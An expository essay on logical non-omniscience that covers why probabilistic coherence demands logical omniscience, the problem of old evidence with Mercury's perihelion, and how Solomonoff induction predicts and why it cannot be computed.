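# Uncomputed consequences in Solomonoff and logical induction: the problem of logical non-omniscience

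## What is an uncomputed consequence, and why can ordinary probability not be uncertain about one?

A reasoner is logically non-omniscient if it does not know everything that follows from what it already believes. All human reasoners are like this. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but knowing the rules does not tell anyone the answer. This is awkward for the theory of prediction, because probability theory, the standard mathematics of uncertain belief, assumes that reasoners know all the consequences of their beliefs. Solomonoff induction, a very general theory of prediction from 1964 that weighs all possible computer programs as explanations of the data, makes the same assumption. Logical induction, proposed in 2016, is an attempt to do without it.

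*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced logical induction, gives a simple example of the gap. Suppose a computer has an input wire and an output wire, and you know exactly which program it runs (a program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgment). You can still be unsure of the output for either of two reasons. The output may depend on an input that was set by a coin toss you didn't see. Or the program may work out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, in which case you have all the information you need but haven't run the program.

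You can only find out about the coin by looking at it, so your uncertainty about it is empirical. Your uncertainty about the digit is logical, which means that thinking alone could remove it, because the program and the definition of pi you already have determine the answer. An uncomputed consequence is a fact like the digit. What the reasoner knows already determines it, and some program would produce it after finitely many steps (it is "computable"), but nobody has yet carried out those steps. Most real questions involve both kinds of uncertainty, since people are unsure how the world is and also what that would imply.

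A computable quantity can still take too many steps to compute in practice. The usual standard for a feasible computation is polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. A laptop can easily find the 87,653rd digit of pi. The mathematician Qiaochu Yuan, in a post introducing the 2016 paper, asks for digit number 10^100, and as far as he knows nobody has the resources to compute it in a reasonable time. That index takes only 101 digits to write down, but the number of steps the known methods need grows with the index itself.

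People still have sensible opinions about such facts. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that nearly everyone would give each possible value of the remote digit a probability of about 1/10, even though nothing random is involved and nobody has proved that the ten digits appear equally often in pi. The prime number theorem gives a reasonable probability of 1/ln N that a large, untested number N is prime, or about 1 in 230 if N is near 10^100. This probability doubles to about 1 in 115 once the reasoner notices that N is odd, and drops to zero once they notice that it ends in 5, although they have observed nothing new about the world.

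### How the axioms rule the doubt out

Probability theory ought to be the place to look for a justification of that 1/10. It turns out to forbid it. To see why, let the theory assign probabilities to sentences in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and fix a set of axioms that the reasoner accepts. A proof is a chain of steps, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule, and a theorem is whatever stands at the end of one. An assignment of probabilities P is coherent if, besides never going below zero, it obeys three conditions, which Yuan sets out:

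- A trivially true sentence has probability 1.
- If the axioms make A and B equivalent, then P(A) = P(B).
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Suppose that A implies B. By the third condition, P(B) = P(B and A) + P(B and not A). Since A implies B, the sentence "B and A" is equivalent to A, so the first term is P(A). The second term is not negative. P(B) is therefore at least P(A), so a consequence is never less probable than the sentence that implies it.

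A coherent reasoner must give a sentence B at least as much probability as any sentence that implies it. Let B be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose the digit is a 7. Then B is provable, and a provable sentence follows from any sentence, including "1+1=2". So a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the negation of B, and B gets probability 0. In either case, the reasoner cannot give B a probability of 1/10. Coherence therefore requires logical omniscience, meaning knowledge of every logical consequence of what one believes.

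The trouble enters through the second condition. "Equivalent" there means that a proof of equivalence exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

Coherence does allow one odd kind of mathematical uncertainty. By a theorem that Yuan attributes to Haim Gaifman, a coherent assignment that gives the axioms probability 1 amounts to a probability distribution over the models of those axioms, the mathematical structures in which they all hold. A sentence that the axioms do not settle is true in some models and false in others, so it can have a probability between 0 and 1. If the axioms are those of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers), the consistency of Peano arithmetic is one such sentence. A digit of pi, however, has the same value in every model. So a coherent reasoner can be unsure about questions that no proof from its axioms can decide, but it must be certain about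 those that a long enough calculation would answer.

A reasoner also cannot assign probability 1/2 to each parity of the digit and keep the other rules of probability. An entry on the Alignment Forum, an online research forum, shows why with a bet on whether the googolth digit (number 10^100 again) is odd. The reasoner has given probability 1/2 to whichever parity is false. A false arithmetical sentence contradicts the axioms, and anything follows from a contradiction, including "I will win a billion dollars". A consequence is never less probable than its premise, so winning the billion must have probability at least 1/2, and the right to place the bet must be worth at least half a billion dollars. The same argument gives every sentence in the language a probability of at least 1/2.

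The statistician I. J. Good noticed this difficulty early, in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). He considers the sentence that the millionth figure of pi is a 7. The theorems of his own system give it a probability of 1 or 0, yet he finds it natural, "at any rate for betting purposes", to put it near 1/10, and he admits that under his theory he must reject that judgment. He suggests replacing the axiom about equivalent propositions with one about propositions that you have seen to be equivalent. A theorem then gets probability 1 once you have proved it, and a set of beliefs that leads to a contradiction is reasonable until someone finds the contradiction. Good also remarks that applied mathematicians and chess players often assume a theorem because it seems very likely and a proof would take too long.

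The repair allows a probability of 1/10 but gives no reason to prefer it to 9/10. Later proposals relax the rule until someone has proved the implication, and Garrabrant and colleagues similarly object that these leave open what the probabilities should be in the meantime.

### Evidence that cannot be weighed until someone does the sums

It might seem that all this concerns only mathematicians, and that someone predicting the weather or the next symbol in a sequence could leave the digits of pi alone. But ordinary learning from evidence runs on logical consequences too. A Bayesian reasoner starts from a prior, the probabilities it holds before the evidence comes in, and revises them by Bayes' rule:

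P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. The factor P(E given H), the likelihood, measures how strongly H leads one to expect E. As the Alignment Forum entry notes, one has to know what H implies to give the likelihood a value.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* introduces Bayesian learning with the solar eclipse of 1919, when expeditions led by Arthur Eddington observed the bending of starlight that general relativity entails. One hypothesis and one piece of evidence can give four combinations of true and false, but the entry includes only three, because it is logically impossible for the theory to be true and light not to bend. This is correct, but it is easy to overlook that someone had to derive the bending from the theory before anyone could leave out the fourth combination.

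Suppose a sealed box prints "odd", and you assign prior probability 1/2 to each of two hypotheses: the box contains a program that prints whether a particular digit of pi is odd or even, or it contains a device that flips a fair coin to decide what to print. The coin device prints "odd" with probability 1/2. The pi program prints it with probability 1 if the digit is odd and 0 if it is even, but you don't know the digit. If the digit is odd, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the pi program to 2/3. If it is even, the observation refutes that hypothesis. If you use 1/2 for the unknown likelihood, your probability for the pi program stays at 1/2. You have the prior and the observation you need to update correctly, but you haven't calculated the digit.

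### The bookie who has done one more calculation

The best-known defence of coherence is a betting argument from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It assumes that someone with credence (degree of belief) p in a sentence will pay up to p × $100 for a ticket worth $100 if the sentence is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the reasoner would accept individually but that together lose money whatever happens. In the encyclopedia's example, a person has credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A, so she pays $75 for a ticket on A and $30 for a ticket on not-A. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $105 to collect $100, and the bookie can make this $5 without knowing anything about A.

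A reasoner who gives 1/2 to "odd" and 1/2 to "even" is safe from that trick, since the two credences sum to 1. But suppose the bookie runs the program and finds that the digit is even. He can then sell the reasoner a ticket that pays $100 on "odd" for $50, which the reasoner considers a fair price, and keep the money. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells (1990) with the general observation that, on de Finetti's definition, a bookie can run a Dutch book as soon as he knows one logical fact that the reasoner does not.

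A bookie who had peeked at the coin would also win $50, and no one would call the victim irrational. Only the loss on the digit counts as a loss "whatever happens", because the coin could have landed the other way, but there is no logically possible world in which the digit is odd. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, argues that the betting argument yields a demand for omniscience only if the worlds considered are restricted to the logically possible ones. Building on a 1967 paper by Ian Hacking, he would count every world that the reasoner has not yet ruled out. His example is a first-year student filling in a four-row truth table for Peirce's Law, the logical truth (((p → q) → p) → p). The student isn't irrational for doubting the formula at the start and growing surer with each row.

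According to the encyclopedia, some defenders of the standard theory answer this by treating omniscience as an idealisation, like the frictionless plane in physics, or as a description of how beliefs would ideally be, without implying that anyone should put achieving it ahead of everything else. Others permit a reasoner to have no credence at all in a logical truth, provided that any credence it does have is 1. These answers are enough for many uses. When the hypotheses concern the bias of a coin and the evidence is twenty tosses, as Pettigrew notes, the logical relations are plain to anyone who understands the set-up, and assuming omniscience does no harm. But none of these answers helps a person who has to bet on the digit tonight, because they can't set a price by knowing only that the ideal credence is either 1 or 0, or by having no credence at all.

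L. J. Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, put the objection in those terms in 1967. In the passage that Hacking took as his starting point, a person has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

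### What a remedy has to deliver

Researchers have no agreed definition of success here, so they list properties that a good reasoner should have and ask which are compatible. Garrabrant and colleagues collect seventeen such properties from the literature, four of which matter most for uncomputed consequences.

The probabilities must be computable, since perfect values assigned by a method that no machine could carry out would replace one kind of omniscience with another. They must also be sensible before the answer is known. For example, a reasoner with no efficient way to do better should give each possible value of a remote digit of pi a probability of about 1/10. The probabilities should also respect patterns among related facts. If one sentence states that a certain program returns 0 on input 7, and another states that it returns 1, a good reasoner that has noticed the conflict will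 give the two sentences a total probability of at most 1 without having run the program. With unlimited time to think, the probabilities should converge to 1 for every theorem and to 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute.

The last of these demands, convergence, is much weaker than it sounds. A reasoner could give probability 1 to both of the conflicting sentences until the program halts, then correct itself, and still satisfy convergence. Even a reasoner that can only wait for proofs converges in this way, so the demands on its probabilities before a proof arrives matter more, and those are harder to state. The estimate "about 1/10" depends on how often similar sentences are true, but the large number N was compared first with all numbers of its size, then with the odd ones, then with those ending in 5, and each comparison gave a different answer. Garrabrant and colleagues concede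 that this demand is hard to formalize.

Computability and convergence also conflict. No program can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it has a proof, so a computable reasoner can approach the coherent assignment but never reach it. The requirements become impossible to meet together if the reasoner must also become certain of a general law after seeing every instance hold. Savage's demand is separate, since a method can be computable and eventually right but still cost more to run than any bet on its answers could repay.

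## Should a theory gain support when a known fact is found to follow from it?

Uncomputed consequences also cause trouble in physics, most famously in general relativity. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the sun, shifts over time faster than Newtonian theory predicts. Astronomers had known about the excess for more than half a century when Einstein turned to it in 1915. They put it at 45 ± 5 seconds of arc per century (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). Einstein had not used this number to build his theory, but when he worked out what the theory implied for Mercury, he got an excess of 43 seconds. He called the match an important confirmation. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, reports that practically all physicists, then and now, regard it as the most powerful of the theory's three early tests.

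The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that Bayesian reasoning cannot account for this. Let H be general relativity and E the excess. By 1915 astronomers were certain of E, so P(E) = 1. P(E given H) is also 1, since supposing that H is true gives you no reason to doubt an observation you are already certain of. Bayes' rule then gives

P(H given E) = 1 × P(H) / 1 = P(H)

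An observation that is already known does not change a theory's probability. This is called the problem of old evidence, and it arises for Copernicus, who relied on observations made over thousands of years, and for Newton, who argued for gravitation from Kepler's laws.

An obvious reply is that E would have raised the probability of H if Einstein hadn't already known it. Daniel Garber accepted in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) that some version of this reply may explain why people still call Mercury good evidence for relativity, long after it stopped changing anyone's mind. But facts about a less informed Einstein don't explain why the real Einstein's confidence rose in 1915. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, avoids the reply, partly because the question of what a scientist would have believed without knowing E may have no sensible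 answer. Without that knowledge, perhaps nobody would have thought of the theory, and a scientist whose life it once saved would be dead.

Garber grants that Glymour's conclusion is sometimes right. If you design a theory to account for a fact, and know from the start that it does, your initial confidence already reflects the fit and should not rise further because of it. Einstein, however, discovered only afterwards, in 1915, that E follows from H. This was a logical fact that a logically omniscient reasoner could never have learned, because it would have seen all the consequences of H as soon as it considered H.

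### Garber's repair

Garber's solution is to treat the entailment as the new evidence. He assigns probabilities only to the sentences that matter for the problem at hand, rather than to every sentence of a language that can express all of science. For Mercury these are H, E and the sentence "H entails E", or L for short. He treats each as a unit with no inner structure, so the three can be true or false in eight combinations, and he counts all eight as possible states of the world. Coherence then rules out only bets that lose in all eight. Since L is true in four of them and false in the other four, coherence allows it any probability.

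One extra rule makes L behave like an entailment by requiring that the state in which H and L are true but E is false have probability 0. Garber proves that a reasoner can obey this rule and still be unsure about nearly every sentence of the form "A entails B".

Suppose a physicist gives H a probability of 0.2. She thinks that L has probability 0.5 if H is true, because the true theory of gravity ought to get Mercury right, and 0.1 if H is false, because a false theory would need some luck. She is certain of E, which leaves four states:

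| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| L true | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| L false | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

The probability of L is 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18. When she derives E from H, she conditions on L as she would on an observation, and the probability of H rises to 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. If she had shown instead that E does not follow, the probability of H would have fallen to 0.10/0.82, or about 0.12. The probability of E is 1 throughout.

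I. J. Good's approach, which he called "evolving probability", does worse here. When his reasoner learns L, it sets P(E given H) to 1 and adjusts its other probabilities as needed to restore coherence. But as Garber points out, P(E given H) is already 1 when E is old evidence, so the reasoner changes nothing.

The rise to 0.56 depends entirely on the physicist's 0.5 and 0.1. Learning L raises the probability of H exactly when L is more probable if H is true than if H is false. If she had swapped the two numbers, the same derivation would have lowered H from 0.2 to about 0.05. Garber proves that for any starting probabilities of H and L strictly between 0 and 1, infinitely many assignments make H go up, and he notes that the same technique yields assignments that lower H or leave it unchanged. He would not expect a rise if, for example, an arbitrary hypothesis in biology turned out to entail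 Kepler's laws. He also says that he found it impossible to specify, in any illuminating way, when a rise is always reasonable. His theory therefore allows the physicist to assign a probability to the entailment before she derives it, and includes a rule for using that probability afterwards, but it doesn't determine what the probability should be.

This leaves a lot open, as the digit of pi from the previous section shows. If "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on are ten separate units, Garber's reasoner may give each a probability of 1/10. It may also give each 9/10, unless someone enters the fact that only one can be true.

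### What Garber's reasoner must still know for free

Garber's reasoner is not omniscient, but it still has to be certain of every tautology built from its units with "and", "or" and "not". Some, such as "H or not H", are easy to check. But a sentence with 100 different units has a truth table of about 10^30 rows, which no computer could go through, and the reasoner must still give the sentence probability 1 if it is true in every row.

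Eells objects that this puts the line between required and optional knowledge in the wrong place. The reasoner may doubt the simple truth "for all x, if x is F then x is F", which counts as a single unit because its structure lies in the word "all", yet must be certain of a tautology that fills a book. The same logical form can also fall on both sides of the line. If the calculator contains a long tautology "if A then B", the reasoner must be certain of it. But H and E, which are single units in the calculator, may have the same inner structure as A and B, and the reasoner may then be unsure whether H entails E. It is hard to see why someone who noticed the first connection would miss the second. Eells would prefer a line based on how complex the logical fact is, though he doesn't try to construct a measure of complexity.

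Skipper and Bjerring add in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that a better choice of language wouldn't solve the problem, because people miss logical consequences mainly due to limited resources for reasoning, not a small vocabulary.

### Can anything guarantee that support goes up?

Richard Jeffrey, also writing in 1983, looked for conditions under which learning L must raise the probability of H. In Eells's simplified version, the important condition is that learning that H implies something definite about Mercury, either E or not-E, without learning which, should not lower your confidence in H.

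You are certain of E, so H has probability 0 if it implies not-E. Your confidence in H after the partial discovery is therefore a weighted average of P(H given L) and 0, so it is lower than P(H given L). If it is also at least as high as your original P(H), then P(H given L) is higher than P(H), and learning L supports the theory.

Eells thinks Jeffrey's condition fails too often. Suppose you consider H equally likely to imply E and to imply not-E. Both weights are then 1/2, and the average can't be more than 1/2. If you already gave H a probability of 0.6, the partial discovery has to lower it, which violates the condition. But the full discovery could still support H. An investigator who expected Einstein's equations to give the wrong value for Mercury would be especially impressed by a match. Eells suspects that Jeffrey's condition fits best when someone designed the theory to explain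 the evidence, which is the case where Garber and Eells agree that the evidence itself adds nothing.

Finding that a theory implies a known fact can also count against the theory. In Jeffrey's example, if a theory of acupuncture turned out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift (the stretching of light as it escapes a massive body), you would suspect that the theory contradicts itself and therefore implies everything. Eells concludes that no single formula identifies when an entailment supports a theory, because the answer depends on what the theory and the evidence are about and on what else the reasoner believes. This seems right, and it means that the physicist's 0.5 and 0.1 have to come from her knowledge of physics.

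### Was it Mercury or the derivation?

Howson thinks that Garber's whole strategy is mistaken. He objects that "H entails E" is really a statement of arithmetic, since logicians can code formulas and proofs as numbers, and he finds it bizarre that arithmetic should confirm a theory of gravity. His main objection is that Garber contradicts the physicists, who say that Mercury's motion confirmed relativity. On Garber's account, the discovery of the entailment confirmed it. Howson agrees that the discovery almost certainly raised Einstein's confidence, but says it doesn't follow that the discovery was the evidence, since a drug might also have raised his confidence without being evidence for relativity.

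Howson's own solution uses Objective Bayesianism, an older school in which a probability measures how plausible a statement is relative to specified information, not necessarily how confident anyone was at the time. You can therefore leave E out of the information, even though everybody knows it, and ask how probable E is under each theory. Its probability is 1 under general relativity and tiny under the only serious rival at the time. If the rival's figure were 1/1000, for example, a prior of 0.2 for relativity would rise to about 0.996. When the two probabilities differ this much, the exact prior hardly matters, as long as it isn't negligible.

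This is a good account of how strongly Mercury supports relativity for someone who has already done the calculation. But we can assign E a probability of 1 given relativity only because Einstein derived the 43 seconds. The day before he did, a physicist with the theory and the observation still had to decide how far to trust the theory and whether the calculation was worth doing, and Howson's method gives her no likelihood to use. Howson replies that logical omniscience is no more of a problem for probability than for deductive logic, which nobody wants to weaken just because no machine can decide every sentence. But he accepts that Bayesians urgently need an account of how evidence bears on mathematical conjectures such as the Riemann hypothesis.

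Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson proposed a new version of Garber's strategy in 2015. As Howson describes it, they replace the statement that H entails E with two statements, X, that H satisfactorily explains E, and Y, that H's closest competitor does. If X and Y satisfy four conditions that Hartmann and Fitelson find plausible, then learning X raises the probability of H, whether or not E already has probability 1. Howson answers that our background standards for explanations already settle whether H explains E. Given those standards, a true X is equivalent to a logical truth, so coherence requires it to have probability 1 from the beginning. His objection works against anyone who wants to keep full coherence, but it assumes what Garber's side disputes, that a reasoner sees everything that follows from its background knowledge. Hartmann and Fitelson's conditions also don't determine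 a particular probability for X.

### Rules that apply only to what you know

Ian Hacking had already proposed a more radical change in 1967, which was to restrict the probability axioms to logical facts that the reasoner knows. A sentence must have probability 1 only if you know it is true, and the probability of "A or B" must be the sum of the probabilities of A and B only if you know that they can't both be true. In Hacking's strict sense of "know", you can know p, "if p then q", and the rule that takes you from these to q, but still not know q because you haven't put them together. So the physicist may doubt that H entails E until she derives it.

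Eells considers Hacking's standard of rationality too weak. Hacking defends his axioms with a betting argument in which the bookie knows no more than the reasoner. If you haven't noticed that your credences conflict, the bookie hasn't either, so he can't exploit you. You therefore count as rational as long as you are unaware of any conflict, however obvious it is.

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, revives and strengthens Hacking's proposal. His rules apply to whatever you are in a position to know, so you can't avoid them by refusing to draw a simple conclusion. Without a proof, though, you are not in a position to know Fermat's Last Theorem. A second restriction, taken from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, is that the rules apply only to questions you are considering or ought to consider, since nobody should fill their head with trivial consequences. In an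 example he borrows, Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger and that she is near one, but she is not confident that she is in danger. She is making a mistake, because the conclusion is one simple step away and she ought to care about it.

Dogramaci also gives rules for changing your mind. For example, if you are considering evidence that puts you in a position to know p, you should raise your credence in p to 1. If you know that exactly one of several statements is true, your credences in them should add up to 1. This second rule improves on Garber's treatment of the digit of pi, because it rules out giving 9/10 to all ten values. But it still permits 0.91 for "the digit is 7" and 0.01 for each of the others. Like Hacking's original, Dogramaci's account lets you assign a credence to an unproved entailment but doesn't specify what that credence should be.

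Pettigrew's student grows surer of Peirce's Law with each row of the truth table. How sure the student becomes after each row again depends on the reasoner, in this case on how the student initially spread their credence over the possible worlds.

### Reasoners who are competent but not omniscient

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show that a reasoner with a single set of credences cannot respect all obvious entailments without also respecting the difficult ones. Suppose your credence never falls when you take an obvious step, such as from A to B or from B to C. Then your credence in C is at least as high as your credence in A. A long proof is a chain of obvious steps, so your credence in its last line is at least as high as your credence in its first, even if finding the proof would take years.

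Their solution is to give one person several sets of credences for different circumstances. They imagine two people looking for a six-letter word that ends in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one of them thinks of it. The other, if asked, could have said straight away that "dreamt" ends in MT. In the same way, a competent reasoner has each obvious logical fact available when attending to the sentences it concerns, without having all of them available at once. Each set of credences is coherent because it covers possible worlds in which words like "and" work in unusual ways. The reasoner can therefore be unsure whether a long sentence is true. When it attends to part of the sentence, it learns how the connecting words work there and conditions on this.

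In Elga and Rayo's main example, Dr Watson can pay £5 for a bet that returns £100 if a certain complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but at first he thinks it might well be true, and the bet looks profitable as long as he gives the sentence a probability above 0.05. He can also think before deciding, which Elga and Rayo treat as one more action with its own drawbacks and benefits. Watson works through the parts of the sentence, ends up giving it probability 0, and declines the bet. This partly answers Savage's question about the effort of thinking, although Elga and Rayo acknowledge a regress, since deciding whether to think also takes thought. Their approach doesn't determine what Watson's first estimate should have been, though he needs one to choose. They simply stipulate that it isn't very low.

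Skipper and Bjerring also want to model reasoners who are competent but not logically omniscient. Elga and Rayo describe Skipper and Bjerring's approach as an alternative that keeps a single set of credences and constrains how it changes over time. The constraints depend on what the reasoner can infer with its limited resources. They can determine what a physicist should believe once she is able to carry out a derivation, but not what credence she should have about one she can't yet manage.

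Logical induction uses a market of betting strategies to assign probabilities to unproved sentences. It is unclear whether it also solves the problem of old evidence, which Garrabrant and colleagues list as an open question in their 2016 paper. They think a solution is plausible, because their reasoner takes account of more strategies over time, and some of these will be good at recognising theories that explain anomalies in old data. But they don't know how to identify the theories that a particular logical inductor is supposed to favour. In the case of Mercury, they would have to find something in the inductor that corresponds to general relativity and show that it gained influence when the theory was found to imply the 43 seconds of arc.

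## How does Solomonoff induction predict, and what happens when its hypotheses cannot be run to the end?

Einstein had to work out what general relativity implied for Mercury's orbit before the known excess in its precession could raise his confidence in the theory. Solomonoff induction leaves out this step. Its hypotheses are computer programs. A program fits the data if its output begins with exactly the symbols seen so far, and its prediction is the next symbol it prints. Solomonoff induction has a strong guarantee of success, but the guarantee requires knowing what every program prints, however long the program takes to print it.

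Leonid Levin gave Ray Solomonoff's proposal a rigorous mathematical form around 1970. In the standard version, the data are bits (0s and 1s) that arrive one at a time, and the predictor assigns a probability to each possible next bit. You can encode many kinds of data as bits, including a weather record or a page of English.

### A prior over all programs

The programs run on a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine if you give it the right program. It reads its program and writes its output one bit at a time, and it can't change a bit it has written. Some programs print forever, while others print a few bits and then go on computing without ever printing again.

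Imagine that you choose the program by flipping a fair coin whenever the machine asks for another bit. The probability that your flips spell out a particular program of l bits is 2^−l, so a 10-bit program has weight 1/1024 and a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output of a program chosen in this way begins with the string x. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write it as a sum:

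M(x) = the sum of 2^−length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

If a program already prints x, the sum leaves out longer programs that start with the same bits, because otherwise the same coin flips would count twice.

After seeing x, you assign probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1, where x1 is x followed by a 1. Suppose the data have eliminated all but three programs, and the shortest is two bits shorter than the second and three bits shorter than the third. Their weights are then in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1. If the shortest program prints 1 next and the other two print 0, the probability of a 1 is 8/11, or about 0.73. Seeing a 1 eliminates the other two programs and leaves the shortest with all the weight. In the actual theory, infinitely many programs always remain, but the calculation is the same.

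Some programs print x and then stop printing. Their weight counts towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so those two can add up to less than M(x). An assignment with this shortfall is called a semimeasure. Dividing M(x0) and M(x1) by their total gives probabilities that add up to 1, and Leike and Hutter note that this normalised version predicts just as well.

Another way to define the universal prior starts from hypotheses that are themselves probabilistic, such as "each bit is 1 with probability 0.7". A semimeasure is semicomputable if some program can produce lower bounds on each of its values that rise towards the true value. A program can list all the semicomputable semimeasures, and you can then take a weighted average of them:

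M(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

Here ν₁, ν₂, … are the semimeasures in the list, and the weights are positive and sum to at most 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) sets the i-th weight to 2^−K(i), where K(i) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number i. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) presents a theorem that the two definitions give the same family of priors. Choosing a universal machine in the program version corresponds to choosing the weights in the average.

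### Why the total loss is bounded

The usual score for such predictions is log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability you gave to the bit that came next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 1 bit for 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and infinite for 0. In the example above, the prediction of 8/11 has a loss of about 0.46 bits if a 1 appears.

Suppose that some program of l bits prints the sequence you are observing, b₁b₂b₃ and so on. Its output begins with every initial stretch of the data, so its weight is always part of the sum, and for every n

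M(b₁…bₙ) ≥ 2^−l

This is the property called dominance, which *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states for every initial stretch of a program. To get the total loss, you add up the losses on the individual bits, which is the same as multiplying the probabilities and taking −log₂ of the product. Each probability is a ratio whose denominator cancels the numerator before it:

M(b₁)/M(empty) × M(b₁b₂)/M(b₁) × … × M(b₁…bₙ)/M(b₁…bₙ₋₁) = M(b₁…bₙ)/M(empty)

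The prior of the empty string is at most 1, so the product is at least 2^−l and the total loss is at most l bits. This holds for every n, so the predictor loses at most l bits over the whole infinite sequence. Using a different universal machine changes the bound by a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the machines.

Whenever the actual bit had a probability of 1/2 or less, the loss was at least 1 bit, so this can happen at most 1000 times if a 1000-bit program prints the sequence. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives a related bound on the errors, where the error on a bit is 1 − p and p is the probability that bit received. For a sequence with a description of k bits, the errors add up to at most k ln 2 (about 0.69k) plus a constant. This follows from the bound on log loss, because 1 − p is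 never more than ln(1/p).

A similar bound holds for probabilistic hypotheses. If a hypothesis has weight w, the mixture's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's total loss by at most −log₂ w, whatever the data. For a weight of 1/1000, the excess is at most 10 bits.

### Where logical omniscience enters

This derivation does not use the program's running time, so the bound is l bits whether the program takes a microsecond or longer than the age of the universe to output each bit.

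For example, consider the sequence in which bit n is 1 if digit number 10^n of pi is odd, and 0 otherwise. A short program prints this sequence. If that program is 500 bits long, the predictor's errors over the whole infinite sequence add up to at most about 350. Its prediction of bit 100, which depends on Yuan's digit number 10^100, may still be a guess, but its errors must eventually shrink towards zero. From then on, it assigns a probability close to 1 to the correct parity of digits far more remote than Yuan's, which nobody could compute with known methods.

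Whether a program's weight belongs in M(x0) or M(x1) depends on what the program prints after x, and the definition assumes logical omniscience by treating that output as known. The program's text already determines its next bit, so that bit is an uncomputed consequence. A Solomonoff predictor can be unsure only about which program is producing the data, not about what a particular program will do. In the example of the sealed box that prints "odd", it would already know the digit of pi and would have no trouble updating.

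In one respect, the universal prior assumes even more logical knowledge than coherence does, since a coherent reasoner may be unsure about questions that no proof settles. For any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that covers basic arithmetic, some programs never print another bit even though the axioms don't prove that they won't. The universal prior still leaves the weight of such a program out of both M(x0) and M(x1).

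### No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence

No computable predictor can have the same guarantee. Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963 while criticising Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which was meant to provide a formal measure of how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam argued that an adequate method should eventually detect any computable pattern, and that it should itself be computable, since otherwise it isn't really a method. He showed that no method of Carnap's kind can meet both requirements.

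In Sterkenburg's simplified version, you take any computable predictor and build a sequence against it. You calculate the probability that the predictor gives to the next bit being 1. If this is more than 1/2, you make the bit 0, and otherwise you make it 1. You then show the predictor this bit and repeat.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example of a computable predictor. After n bits of which k were 1s, it gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to another 1. To build a sequence that defeats it, we make the next bit 0 whenever this probability is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The probability starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. It then rises to 2/3, so the second bit is 0, which brings it back to 1/2 and makes the third bit 1. The result is the simple pattern 101010…, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. If we improve the rule to detect alternation,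 the same procedure produces a more complicated sequence that defeats the improved version.

The sequence built against a computable predictor is also computable, because the predictor's program with a few extra lines can print it. The predictor loses at least 1 bit at every position, so its total loss grows without limit. The universal prior therefore can't be computable. If it were, some program of l bits would print the sequence built against it, and the prior's total loss on that sequence would have to stay below l bits and also grow without limit.

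In response, Carnap sought to cover only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam thought a good method should be able to learn, for example, that every prime-numbered position is red. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. His position is reasonable, but it gives up the universality Solomonoff wanted.

Putnam also thought that ordinary science escapes his argument. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and at each point they can use the earliest one that still fits the data. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, scientists will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, agrees with earlier critics that this comparison is unfair to Carnap. The scientists' method succeeds on every computable sequence only if someone supplies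 a stream of hypotheses that includes all the computable ones, and no program can produce exactly such a stream. If we count the source of the hypotheses as part of the method, the scientists' method also cannot be both computable and universal.

### How far the predictions are from computable

Levin's version avoids Putnam's argument by allowing hypotheses that may stop printing. No program can list exactly the hypotheses that assign proper, computable probabilities to all sequences, but a program can list every program, including those that get stuck. This makes it possible to approximate M(x) from below. As Leike and Hutter explain, you run all programs in parallel and add 2^−length(p) to a running total whenever a program p finishes printing x. The total never falls and converges to M(x), but you can't tell how much remains to be added.

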